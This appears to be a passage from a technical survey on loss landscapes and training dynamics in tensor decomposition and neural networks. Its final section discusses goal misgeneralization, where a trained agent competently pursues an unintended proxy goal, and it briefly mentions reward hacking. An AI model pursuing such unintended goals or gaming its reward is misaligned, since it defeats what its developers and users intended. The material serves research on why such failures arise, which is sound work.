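Unlike a matrix, a tensor usually determines its components. The quadratic x² + y² also equals ½(x + y)² + ½(x − y)², so the matrix behind it fits components along the axes and along the diagonals equally well. At degree four, the diagonals give

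¼(x + y)⁴ + ¼(x − y)⁴ = ½x⁴ + 3x²y² + ½y⁴,

which is not x⁴ + y⁴.

Tensors are useful for latent-variable models, which explain data through unobserved quantities. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) considers n independent sources, each randomly +1 or −1, and sensors that record a rotated mixture of them. The covariance matrix of the recordings is the identity for every rotation, so it contains no information about the source directions, but the fourth moments do. Along a unit direction u, the average fourth power of the recording is 3 − 2Σ(aᵢ·u)⁴, where aᵢ is the direction of source i. This equals 1 along a single source and 2 halfway between two sources. Topic models, hidden Markov models and mixtures of Gaussians lead to similar tensors.

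### The orthogonal case

Suppose a tensor of order four has n components of strength 1 that are perpendicular to each other, as in the example of the sources. In coordinates along the components, finding one of them means maximizing

f(x) = x₁⁴ + … + xₙ⁴

over vectors of length 1. (This is a climb, so maxima take the place of minima, and a saddle is strict if f curves upward in some direction.) Along the sphere, the slope in coordinate i is 4xᵢ(xᵢ² − f). At a critical point, each coordinate is therefore either zero or has xᵢ² = f, which means that all the nonzero coordinates have the same magnitude. If p of them are nonzero, each is ±1/√p and f = 1/p.

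Each coordinate can be zero, positive or negative, but they can't all be zero, so there are 3ⁿ − 1 critical points. Only the 2n points with a single nonzero coordinate are maxima, and these are the components and their negatives. For n = 10, 20 of the 59,048 critical points are maxima at height 1, 1,024 are minima at height 0.1, and the other 58,004 are saddles.

If two coordinates are nonzero, making their squares unequal while keeping the sum of the squares fixed raises f. The upward curvature in that direction is 8/p, which is at least 0.8 for n = 10, so the landscape is benign. Ge and colleagues introduced the strict-saddle condition in 2015 and used it to prove that stochastic gradient descent with added noise gets close to a component in a polynomial number of steps.

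### Which component a run finds

With unequal strengths λᵢ, the function becomes f(x) = Σλᵢxᵢ⁴. It still has 3ⁿ − 1 critical points and 2n maxima, but the maxima no longer all have the same height. If one component is strongest, only that component and its negative are global maxima. The other maxima are spurious by the definition used so far, although each is a correct component.

The component a run finds depends on where it starts, so the list of critical points alone doesn't determine it. Under gradient flow on the sphere, the quantity qᵢ = λᵢxᵢ² grows at the relative rate 8(qᵢ − f). The largest q therefore stays the largest, and the run converges to its component. *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives the same rule for the tensor power method, a standard algorithm for this problem.

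For a matrix, the corresponding function is Σλᵢxᵢ², and the ratio x₁²/x₂² grows exponentially at the fixed rate 4(λ₁ − λ₂). The strongest mode therefore eventually dominates from any starting point where its component is nonzero. The table compares the two cases for strengths 2 and 1.

| Squared coordinates at the start | Strength × squared coordinate | Tensor of order four finds | Matrix finds |
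|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.6 | stronger | stronger |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.7 | weaker | stronger |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.02 and 0.99 | weaker | stronger |

In two dimensions, a random start leads to the stronger component about 61% of the time. In ten dimensions, with one component of strength 2 and nine of strength 1, the share falls to about 22%. Deflation can recover the remaining components by subtracting the one just found and running the method again.

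The same dependence appears when several components are estimated from noisy samples. *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA* (2024) shows that stochastic gradient descent can recover all of them from random starts, but possibly in a permuted order that depends on the signal strengths and the initial correlations. For matrices with well-separated strengths, each estimate converges to the corresponding component.

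*The Global Topology of Orthogonally Decomposable Tensor Landscapes* (Siu, September 2026) shows how the peaks connect by computing how the region above a given height breaks into pieces as the height changes. With strengths 2 and 1, the peaks have heights 2 and 1, and a path from the lower to the higher must descend to 2/3. In general, a path from a weaker peak to the strongest never has to fall below half the weaker peak's height.

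Siu concludes that the landscape is much simpler than the number of critical points suggests, because most critical points pair with others at almost the same height. With ten equal strengths, for instance, points with ten nonzero coordinates (height 0.100) pair with points that have nine (height 0.111). But a run that has reached a weaker peak still stays there, since gradient ascent never goes down.

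Siu's results also cover odd orders, where one maximum is not a component. With ten equal strengths at order three, this maximum is the point where every coordinate equals −1/√10. Gradient flow ends there if all ten coordinates start negative, which happens for about one random start in a thousand. Flipping the sign of every starting coordinate avoids this.

### Components that overlap

If the components are not perpendicular, they may not even be critical points. Take two components of strength 1 in a plane, 60 degrees apart. At an angle δ from the line halfway between them, f equals (6 + 4cos 2δ − cos 4δ)/8. Its only maxima are at δ = 0 and the opposite point. The two peaks have merged, so gradient ascent finds the average of the components instead of either one.

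*Multi-subspace power method for decomposing partially symmetric tensors* (Wang, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by first transforming the tensor. It recovers the original components from the critical points of the transformed problem and proves that its version of the power method converges globally.

Perpendicularity is impossible if there are more components than dimensions. Ge and Ma (2017), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, studied this overcomplete case for n random Gaussian vectors aᵢ in d dimensions, with

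f(x) = Σ(aᵢ·x)⁴

on the unit sphere. At a random point, each product aᵢ·x is roughly a standard Gaussian number, whose fourth power averages 3, so f is about 3n. At a point aligned with one of the vectors, that vector alone contributes about d². The peaks stand out from the background as long as n is well below d².

Their theorem holds for large d and for n between d^(1+ε) and d^(2−ε), where ε is any small positive constant. For any fixed ζ between 0 and 1/3, the region where f is at least 3(1 + ζ)n has, with high probability, exactly 2n local maxima. Each is close to one of the vectors or its negative, scaled to length 1. The region still contains exponentially many saddles. A sharper version lowers the threshold to 3n plus a constant times √(nd).

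To prove this, Ge and Ma use the Kac–Rice formula to show that the expected number of maxima in this region away from the components is exponentially small. They show directly that there is exactly one maximum near each component.

The threshold is only slightly above the typical value of f at a random start, but a random start almost never reaches it. For d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the value of f at random points has a mean of 30,000 and a standard deviation of about 980. With ζ = 0.1, the threshold is 33,000, about three standard deviations above the mean. Even for the sharper version, the gap measured in standard deviations grows like √d.

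The theorem therefore doesn't rule out spurious maxima at the objective values where ordinary runs begin. Ge and Ma conjecture that a constant number of gradient steps is enough to reach the region it covers, partly because the first step raises the objective by about √(nd). In experiments, gradient ascent from random starts finds components when n is much larger than d.

*Guaranteed Noisy CP Tensor Recovery via Riemannian Optimization on the Segre Manifold* (2025) gives a later guarantee for noisy decomposition, but it doesn't close this gap because it requires components with little overlap and a sufficiently accurate starting point.

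### When there is no best approximation

So far, we have looked for one component per run. We can also fit several at once by minimizing the squared difference between the tensor and a sum of r components. This problem always has a solution for matrices, given by the r strongest modes, but it may not have one for tensors of order three or more.

de Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, explain this with a tensor that corresponds to the polynomial 3x²y. It has rank three, but two components can approximate it as closely as one likes:

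n(x + y/n)³ − nx³ = 3x²y + 3xy²/n + y³/n².

At n = 100, the error is about 0.017, and the two components each have size about 100 and nearly cancel. No pair of components reaches zero error, so the loss has no global minimum, and training can bring the error toward zero only by sending the weights to infinity. The weights also went to infinity for the matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), but only from some starting points, and that problem had exact solutions.

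De Silva and Lim prove that the set of third-order tensors with no best rank-two approximation has positive volume, so a random tensor can be one of them. Changing how the error is measured doesn't help, but a best approximation always exists when the rank is one or when the model has enough components to fit the target exactly.

### Fitting all components at once

Fitting all components together makes the landscape harder, even when an exact solution exists. In 2015, Ge and colleagues compared two losses on a tensor with ten perpendicular components. With the usual squared error, stochastic gradient descent often made little progress for long periods and sometimes failed to converge within 10,000 steps.

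Their alternative loss penalizes overlap between the fitted vectors. For each pair of vectors, it multiplies their squared coordinates along each true component and sums the products. The loss is zero only if no two vectors have nonzero coordinates along the same component, so at zero loss, n unit vectors in n dimensions must each match a different component. They proved that this loss has no spurious minima and that all its saddles are strict. In their experiments, it always converged within 10,000 steps.

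Arjevani and Vinograd (2023), in *Symmetry & Critical Points for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition Problems*, found some of the points that can slow training on squared error. They studied order-three tensors with d perpendicular components of strength 1, fitted with d vectors. At one critical point, d − 1 vectors are correct and the last is zero, which gives a loss of 1. Growing the last vector to length s in the missing direction changes the loss to (1 − s³)², the same form as near the flat saddle of a three-layer linear network. They report that gradient methods from ordinary random starts get stuck near this saddle for long periods.

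At another saddle, two fitted vectors both equal (½, ½) in the plane spanned by two true components. The loss there is 1.5, and only two of the d² independent directions have negative curvature. *Symmetry Breaking in Symmetric Tensor Decomposition* (2021) shows that squared error also has spurious minima, which lack some of the symmetry of the global minima.

*Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition* (Wang, Wu et al., 2020) proved that extra components don't remove all the bad local minima. In the smallest case of its construction, the target is x³ − 3xy², and at least five fitted components all point along x and add up to x³. Tilting one of them towards y adds a positive amount of xy², while the target needs a negative amount, so no small change lowers the loss. The fit can escape if one component shrinks to zero while another grows to compensate, which keeps the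 loss constant, and the first then regrows in a new direction. Gradient descent doesn't move along a path of constant loss, so the paper's algorithm restarts one component at regular intervals.

Even-order problems can have a still simpler kind of bad local minimum. An example is fitting the number 1 with a single term αw⁴, using the loss (1 − αw⁴)². If α is negative, any nonzero w makes the output negative, so training shrinks w. From α = −1 and w = 0.1, gradient flow approaches w = 0 and α ≈ −0.999, where the loss is 1. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) shows that such minima exist at any width and attract a positive share of starting points.

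The same paper proves that sufficiently wide networks always have a path out along which the loss never rises, though training may never follow it. In the example, one can set w = 0, change α from −1 to 1 at constant loss, and then increase w. For order-four tensors in ten dimensions, the theorem requires 715 components.

### Benign landscapes that are still hard

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, September 2026) gives a condition that excludes bad minima for tree tensor networks, a related family of models in which small tensors pass their outputs up a tree. The family includes deep linear networks, where the tree is a single chain, and Tucker decompositions, where it is a star. A Tucker decomposition combines the directions of each index through a full core tensor instead of a list of strengths.

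A proven theorem states that if the network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum whose weights have the smallest possible norm for their output is global. Gradient flow preserves this minimum-norm condition, which generalizes the balance between layers in deep linear networks. Without the condition, bad local minima can exist, but there is always a path out along which the loss never rises. The main theorems have been checked with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem doesn't cover sums of rank-one components such as αw⁴, though the bad minimum in that example also has unnecessarily large weights, since α = 0 would give the same output.

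These networks can also compute parity, which is whether the number of ones among n inputs is odd. No method that uses only approximate averages over the data, as full-batch gradient descent does, can learn the parity of an unknown subset of inputs in polynomial time. For parity, Furman and colleagues found a saddle at a half-learned solution, where no direction that lowers the loss can be detected from derivatives of order below n/2. With 40 inputs, a move of length 0.1 from this saddle would lower the loss by roughly 0.1²⁰.

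### Learning one component after another

Fitting a tensor with more vectors than it has components can also restore the strongest-first order that a single run lacks. In a 2021 experiment, Ge and colleagues used 50 vectors with initial length 10⁻¹⁵ to fit a tensor with five perpendicular components, each 1.2 times as strong as the next. In all five runs, the loss fell in steps, and the stronger components were generally learned first.

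This fits the earlier rule because each small vector w first turns towards the component with the largest product of strength and squared coordinate. Once w is aligned with a component of strength λ, its squared length grows at the rate 4λ. Vectors aligned with stronger components therefore become large sooner, and with many vectors, at least one probably aligns with the strongest. In the example where a random start finds the strongest component 22% of the time, the chance that all 50 starts miss it is about four in a million.

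The growth is exponential because Ge and colleagues divide each term by the squared length of w. Without this division, zero would be a flat saddle.

"Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition" proves that a modified gradient flow recovers all the components of a tensor when they are perpendicular, fitting larger components before smaller ones. The number of vectors it uses is polynomial in the dimension. The modified flow adds a small penalty on the weights and, in the middle of each training phase, restarts every vector that is still small. The restarts make the phases nearly independent, which the proof needs. The proof doesn't cover the plain gradient flow used in the paper's experiment.

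Wang and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for components that may overlap, their algorithm needs about r^(2.5l) log d vectors for a target of rank r and order l, apart from factors that depend on the accuracy. Lazy training needs about d^(l−1). For d = 1,000 and l = 3, ignoring constants, their algorithm needs fewer vectors than lazy training only if r is at most 4.

### A preference for low tensor rank

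With some entries missing, many tensors fit the data exactly, as in matrix completion. Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*, showed that training from small weights again favours low rank. If the vectors within each component start with equal lengths, the size σ of a component of an order-N tensor obeys

σ' = Nγσ^(2 − 2/N),

where γ measures how well its direction matches the remaining error. This is the mode equation for an N-layer linear network, with γ in place of the mode's remaining error.

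In the main experiment, the target was a 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 tensor of rank five with 2,000 of its 10,000 entries known. The model had 1,000 components, but when their initial values were small enough, only five grew substantially, and those five reconstructed the target accurately. With fewer known entries, training found tensors of lower rank than the target.

The theorem covers only the first component. It assumes that one component starts sufficiently ahead of the others and that the loss is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If the initial weights are small enough, training then stays close to a path of rank-one tensors for any chosen length of time, but the required initial scale shrinks exponentially with that time. If all such rank-one paths converge to the same solution, training from small enough weights gets arbitrarily close to it.

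*Implicit Regularization for Tubal Tensor Factorizations via Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that ordinary gradient descent from small random weights converges to a low-rank solution, however many extra components the model has. Rank here means tubal rank, which treats a third-order tensor as a matrix whose entries are vectors. The result leaves the corresponding question open for the usual tensor rank.

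Razin and colleagues also tested whether low tensor rank suits real data. A function of a black-and-white image with 784 pixels is a tensor of order 784, with one two-valued index per pixel. A rank-one tensor of this size has roughly 1,568 adjustable numbers. Rank-one tensors could separate each MNIST digit from the others fairly accurately, on both training and test images, but they did little better than a constant guess when the labels were shuffled. The researchers fixed the rank in advance, so the result shows that low rank suits the digits, but not that a neural network would find a low-rank solution without that constraint.

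## Networks with nonlinearities and attention

Phase retrieval amounts to training a single neuron that squares its input. Practical networks have many neurons with other activation functions, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Even a single ReLU can create spurious local minima. For example, with one weight w and the loss ½(1 − max(0, w))², the output is 0 and the loss is ½ for every negative w, so small changes to w have no effect. Gradient descent that starts at a negative w never moves, although the loss is zero at w = 1.

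*Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova, 2026) describes Safran and Shamir's computer-assisted proof that ReLU networks have spurious local minima. It also cites results showing that such minima disappear with high probability if the last hidden layer is wide enough.

### A complete list for cubic neurons

Ibragimov and colleagues classified every critical point of the loss for one kind of nonlinear network, which has one input x, one output and one hidden layer. The output is a constant plus a term v(wx + b)³ from each hidden neuron. The target is a sloping straight line, and the loss is the squared error integrated over an interval.

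Suppose the target is x itself, on the interval from −1 to 1. Three neurons can fit it exactly, because

(x + 1)³ + (x − 1)³ − 2x³ = 6x.

With fewer than three neurons the loss has no global minimum. A single neuron can get as close as one likes, since

((1 + εx)³ − 1) / (3ε) = x + εx² + ε²x³/3,

but the weight 1/(3ε) goes to infinity as ε shrinks. The tensor with no best approximation had the same problem.

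A single neuron also has a spurious local minimum where it computes 1.4x³, the multiple of x³ with the lowest loss (0.107, compared with 0.667 for an output of zero). Wider networks also have such minima. At each one, every neuron equals zero at the midpoint of the interval, the neurons together compute 1.4x³, and exactly one neuron slopes the same way as the target. If two or more do, the point is a saddle. With ten neurons, only 10 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns have exactly one match, so these minima seem rare in wide networks, though the theorem doesn't measure how many starting points lead to them.

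This complete classification is very narrow, because a linear network could fit the same target perfectly. Earlier work that Ibragimov and colleagues cite covered straight-line targets for three other activations. It found no spurious minima for two of them, the square and the leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero).

### Small networks inside large ones

Part of the list of critical points depends only on the architecture, and this part can be found for much larger networks. Zhang and colleagues, cited earlier for their work on saddle-to-saddle dynamics in linear networks, consider any layer that sums the contributions of separate units. A unit can be a neuron, an attention head, or a convolutional kernel (a small filter slid across an image). The researchers proved that every critical point of a network reappears as a critical point of any wider network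 with the same architecture.

The simplest construction copies a neuron and divides its outgoing weight between the two copies. If a one-neuron network has a critical point at incoming weight u = 1 and outgoing weight v = 2, a two-neuron network has one where both incoming weights are 1 and the outgoing weights are 0.5 and 1.5. Both networks compute the same output. The slope of the loss along each outgoing weight is the same as in the smaller network, and the slope along each incoming weight is a fraction of its original value, so all the slopes are still zero.

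Another construction adds a unit with all its weights at zero, provided such a unit outputs nothing. Fukumizu and Amari described both constructions in 2000. Zhang and colleagues added two more, one for units whose output scales with their incoming weights, such as ReLU neurons, and one for linear units. The saddles that training visits usually come from these two or from the zero-unit construction, rather than from plain copying.

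The best solution of a narrow network therefore becomes a critical point of a wider one, even if its loss is far from zero. In the diag(3, 1) example, the global minimum of the network with one hidden unit becomes the saddle at loss 0.5 in the network with two. In a nonlinear network, this critical point could also be a local minimum, but under mild conditions it is a saddle.

The same symmetry produces paths between these points. If two units have identical weights, they have identical gradients, so gradient flow keeps them identical. A unit at zero stays at zero, and two ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional. Each of these conditions defines an invariant manifold, a set of weights that gradient flow never leaves once inside. On such a manifold, the network behaves as if it had fewer units.

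If a wide network sits at a saddle where it uses h units, a small push that breaks exactly one of the conditions moves it onto a manifold with h + 1 effective units. If training then converges, it ends at a critical point that a network of h + 1 units could also have. Repeating this adds one neuron, kernel or head at a time. "Simple" then has a definite meaning for each architecture, such as low rank for a linear network and few kinks for a ReLU network with one input.

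These theorems also apply to deep networks, but they don't show that training receives the right kind of push, because ordinary random weights violate all the conditions at once.

### Two ways to separate the stages

In linear networks, the data provide the push, because the strongest mode outgrows the others and brings the weights close to the rank-one manifold.

Linear attention gets there differently. An attention head has key and query weights, which determine how strongly one position in a sequence draws on another, and value weights, which determine what it takes from there. Ordinary attention normalizes the strengths with a function called softmax, and linear attention leaves this out. Consider again the task of reading examples of a linear rule and applying the rule to a new input. If the inputs are single numbers with variance λ and the list of examples is very long, a head with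 value, key and query weights v, k and q outputs λvkq times the correct answer. The loss is proportional to

(1 − λvkq)²,

so this is the three-weight chain again, with its flat saddle at zero. If the three weights start at the same small size a, then a grows at the rate λ²a².

With several heads, each initially grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, which strongly favours the largest. If λ = 1 and two heads start at 0.02 and 0.01, the second has only reached 0.019 when the first reaches 0.5. Under the exponential growth of a two-layer linear network, the second would have reached 0.25. Zhang and colleagues used an approximation to the early dynamics to derive the same kind of separation for units whose output is quadratic in their incoming weights. When one unit has grown to about size 1, all the others are still about as small as at the start.

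When inputs have several dimensions, one such head can learn only part of the rule. Training then stalls at a saddle until the next head begins to learn. If each head has a single merged matrix instead of separate key and query weights, one head can fit the whole rule, so the heads are not learned one after another.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions. In a linear network, as noted earlier, extra hidden units hardly matter and equal strengths leave only the initial plateau. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, linear attention responded differently:

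- More heads shorten the plateaus. With many random heads, the two largest tend to start close together. In the example above, a second head that started at 0.019 would have reached 0.22 instead of 0.019.
- Equal strengths in the data shorten the plateaus but don't remove them, because the heads still start at different sizes.

Near zero, many other activations behave like the first nonzero term of their Taylor series. For example, tanh (a smooth S-shaped function) is almost linear there, so a tanh network's early weights become nearly rank one. But if tanh neurons have proportional weights, those weights don't stay proportional as they grow. Early alignment is therefore not enough to guide the network to the one-neuron saddle, and Zhang and colleagues expect no saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. With the activation x·tanh(x), which is quadratic near zero, training did proceed in stages.

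It is still open whether the four constructions give all the critical points. If they did, then at every plateau in a loss curve the network would be computing a function that a narrower network could compute. However, particular data sets may add other critical points, and the analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks.

### The wait depends on the number of small layers

For deep networks, theorists know most about the first plateau. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long it lasts for smooth activations that pass through zero with a positive slope, such as tanh. The first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary size.

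In a chain of single weights, for example, each small weight w grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other small weights, which is w^(r − 1) if all r are equal. The large weights change only the constant of proportionality. With that constant set to 1, w grows from ε to 0.1 in the following time:

| Small layers | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
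| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

These escape times match those of a deep linear network with r layers, regardless of how many other layers the network has. Rawal and DeWeese proved the same scaling for full nonlinear networks. The time to leave the saddle therefore grows only like log(1/ε) for a 20-layer network with two small layers, but like 1/ε² for a four-layer network with four small layers.

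In linear networks the proof would depend on the conserved difference between neighbouring layers. A smooth activation σ breaks this conservation law, and Rawal and DeWeese found that the violation depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is a neuron's input. This quantity is zero for ReLU and about −⅔z³ for tanh near z = 0. At z = 0.1 the tanh value is about −0.0007, so the layers stay almost balanced while the signals are small.

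The wait is also inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the vector obtained by averaging output times input over the data, which can be computed before training. In tests on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), the researchers fitted one constant for each r at a single starting scale, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at other scales. The pattern also held for ordinary gradient descent and for small batches.

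The result requires that the target correlate linearly with the input and that the initial network correlate positively with the target. If the target has no linear correlation with the input, as with y = x² and symmetric inputs, Γ is zero and the theory gives no escape time. Flipping the sign of the last layer flips the sign of the network's correlation with the target, so about half of ordinary random starts fail the second condition. In the three-weight chain, equal negative starting weights failed it, and training never left the saddle.

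### Several features at once

The same analysis gives a case where a network does not learn features one at a time. Suppose the target is a sum of two nonlinear features, with weights 3 and 1, that depend on perpendicular input directions, and the inputs have equal variance in every direction. Rawal and DeWeese proved that if the output is a single number, the network's correlations with the two features grow together, in the ratio 3 to 1, throughout the first escape. With the linear target diag(3, 1), by contrast, training fits the larger entry first.

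When a network has one output, the correlations between inputs and output form a single vector, so there is only one mode, however many features contribute to it. Several outputs give a matrix of correlations, which can have several modes of different strengths. Features can also cancel each other. When the researchers turned two equally strong features towards opposite directions, the escape took longer, as the formula for Γ predicts.

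This covers only the parts of the features that a linear function can capture. The network still has to learn the nonlinear parts, possibly in stages.

### Deep ReLU networks start with low rank

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyzes the saddle at the origin by separating the direction of the weights from their size. This is possible because, close to the origin, doubling all the weights of an L-layer network multiplies the change in the loss by 2ᴸ. A Taylor series or Hessian can't describe this saddle because ReLU has a kink at zero. The direction of the weights settles first, and their size then grows along it. The paper calls such a direction an escape direction and studies the fastest one.

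In the fastest direction, the later layers are close to rank one because the total size of the weights is limited. If the squares of a layer's entries add up to 1, the layer can pass on a signal at full strength only if it has rank one. With two equal singular values, it passes on at most 71%. In the fastest direction, only a few layers can lose this much, and once the signal is nearly one-dimensional, it stays that way. The theorem bounds the ratio of layer ℓ's second singular value to its first by a constant times ℓ^(−1/4).

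This decline is slow, and the constant can be large. In the paper's small example, eight points lie on a circle and their targets alternate between 1 and −1. If deeper networks escaped at the same speed as the three-layer network in that example, the bound would give no information about layers before roughly the 115,000th. The theorem is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is at realistic depths.

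The example shows that the first layer need not have rank one in the fastest escape. The fastest escape with rank-one layers has speed 0.414, but a first layer of rank two gives a speed of 0.5, and wider networks reached this faster direction more often. In a deep linear network, by contrast, every layer has rank one in the fastest escape.

Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer ReLU network on MNIST from small weights. After the first plateau, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second appeared towards the end of training. They conjecture that the network's "bottleneck rank" rises in steps. The bottleneck rank is the smallest number of intermediate values through which the whole computation could pass.

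Training is less well understood at later saddles. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) studied saddles where some neurons have only zero weights, in networks whose output scales with a power of the weights. They proved that training started close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the small weights remain small and settle into a direction. In their experiments, training then moved to another saddle of the same kind, and neurons that had stayed idle remained idle on the way. Nobody has proved that a deep nonlinear network follows this pattern throughout training. Kumar and Haupt used the pattern to design an algorithm that starts with one neuron per layer, adds neurons with carefully chosen weights, and retrains after each addition.

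### A digit and a vehicle

A network that learns simple features first may never learn the others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with images that each had an MNIST digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph. In one class the digit was always 0 and the photograph showed a car. In the other, the digit was 1 and the photograph showed a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, but the digits were much easier to distinguish.

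Researchers tested which half of the image a trained network used by replacing one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. The network's performance fell to chance when the digits were replaced but was essentially unchanged when the vehicles were replaced, so it had learned to classify by the digit and ignore the vehicle.

The order of learning partly explains this. In the diag(3, 1) problem, learning the stronger mode leaves an error that only the weaker mode can remove. By contrast, learning the digit alone removes almost all of the error, so little gradient remains for learning about vehicles.

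But Shah and colleagues found the same preference in artificial data where the simple feature was less reliable. A straight line through the simple feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100% but needed a boundary with several pieces. The networks still relied only on the simple feature. This left errors that the other features could remove, so a vanishing gradient can't be the whole explanation. Neither combining several trained networks nor adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples, helped.

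The swap test measures what affects the output, not what the network represents internally. The networks in the giveaway-pixel experiment still represented the cue they relied on less, so the hidden layers may contain information about the vehicle even when it doesn't affect the output.

### Are solvable models the start of a science?

Simon and colleagues argue that solvable models, along with other evidence, point towards a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics. Physicists gained much of their intuition from systems they could solve exactly, such as the hydrogen atom. Similarly, researchers learned from deep linear networks what to look for in larger networks, including plateaus and a preference for low rank. Learning mechanics would predict average behaviour and coarse quantities rather than follow every weight, and experiments would test its predictions.

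Each of the main solvable models captures nonlinearity in either the training dynamics or the function the network computes, but not both. Deep linear networks have nonlinear training dynamics but can compute only linear functions, while lazy networks can compute nonlinear functions but their training is as simple as linear regression. Theories of lazy training predict test error well in that regime, but they often overestimate how much data ordinary networks need. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no general model combines both kinds of nonlinearity, and they list finding one first among ten open directions.

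They also answer several objections, including that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without finding it. They reply that successful large networks are recent, that theorists can measure far more in them, and that other sciences took decades too.

Another objection is that language models are too complicated for theory. Defenders of theory agree that a full theory is a long way off, but say that partial theories are already useful. For example, engineers can now tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one, thanks to a theory of how weights and step sizes should scale with width. This example supports theory in general more than it supports landscape theorems, because the scaling theory came from studying infinitely wide networks, not from listing critical points.

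Critics also say that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to explain what people care about, such as a model's capabilities and goals. Simon and colleagues compare their theory, learning mechanics, to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary and place learning mechanics furthest from behaviour.

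In April 2026, they responded to the suggestion that AI will work out the theory before people do. They said they expected human experts to stay involved for a transitional period, and that human oversight of AI will need a theory people can understand.

The last objection is that the field needs a theory of data instead, and they answer that it needs both. The results on linear networks support this answer, because the data affect those networks only through a few quantities, such as the strengths and directions of the modes. Rawal and DeWeese likewise reduce the data's effect on the scale of the first wait to a single number, Γ. Neither description explains why digits are easier for a network to learn than vehicles.

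## What the results say about how goals form in training

The image classifier could ignore the vehicles because the digits alone were enough to fit its training data. Something similar can happen with goals in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. Training adjusts the weights of the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. If two goals earn the same rewards during training, the rewards can't determine which one the agent will pursue later.

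Here, a "goal" means a stable preference in behaviour that shows up in situations outside training. An agent that goes to the red object before the blue one in most new mazes prefers red in this sense, whatever happens inside the network.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. The standard example is a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse has misgeneralized if it runs efficiently to the empty corner, whereas bumping into walls would show that it had lost its competence. This differs from reward hacking, where the training reward is wrong.

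*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the semi-formal definition by Langosco and colleagues requires the agent to earn a low reward by the intended standard but doesn't specify how low.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make the connection to optima precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (reach the corner) is also optimal for the true goal (reach the cheese). If all the training mazes are non-distinguishing, a complete list of optimal policies includes both corner-seekers and cheese-seekers, and their optimality doesn't distinguish them. Matrix completion had the same problem with its many exact solutions.

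### Two features that always agree

A linear example shows how training can settle the matter anyway. It is only an illustration, not a model of a real agent. A system sees two features, of size 1 and 3, which always have the same sign in training, and it has to output that sign. With weights w₁ and w₂, the loss is

½(1 − w₁ − 3w₂)².

Every point on the line w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 is a global minimum, and there are no other critical points. The weights (1, 0) use only the small feature and (0, ⅓) only the large one.

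The gradient always points along (1, 3), so descent from zero ends at (0.1, 0.3). The small feature then contributes 0.1 to the output and the large one 0.9. If the features conflict, with values 1 and −3, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the system follows the larger feature. (The sign-based version of Adam from the section on linear networks would end at (0.25, 0.25) and output −0.5.)

Earlier training changes the result. In the table, "small feature alone" means that the large feature is zero during that stage.

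| Training from zero | Final weights | Output in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.8 |
| Small feature alone, then both | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both, then small feature alone | (1, 0.3) | 0.1 |

In the second row, the system already has zero loss when the large feature appears, so it learns nothing about it.

If the features conflict in 1% of the training examples, and the small feature gives the right answer in those, the loss then has only one minimum, at (1, 0). But gradient flow from zero still gets close to (0.1, 0.3) within half a unit of time, when the loss has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.016. The output on conflicting examples keeps the wrong sign until about 16 units of time have passed. Someone who stopped training when the loss looked low would get a system that follows the wrong feature.

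### Controllers and unseen starting states

The linear quadratic regulator, a basic problem in control theory, is the closest problem to reinforcement learning that has an exact analysis. The state x of a system, such as the position and speed of a machine, changes at each step to Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices and u is the control. The controller sets u = Kx, and the loss is a weighted sum of the squared states and controls over time. Policy gradient is gradient descent on this loss as a function of K.

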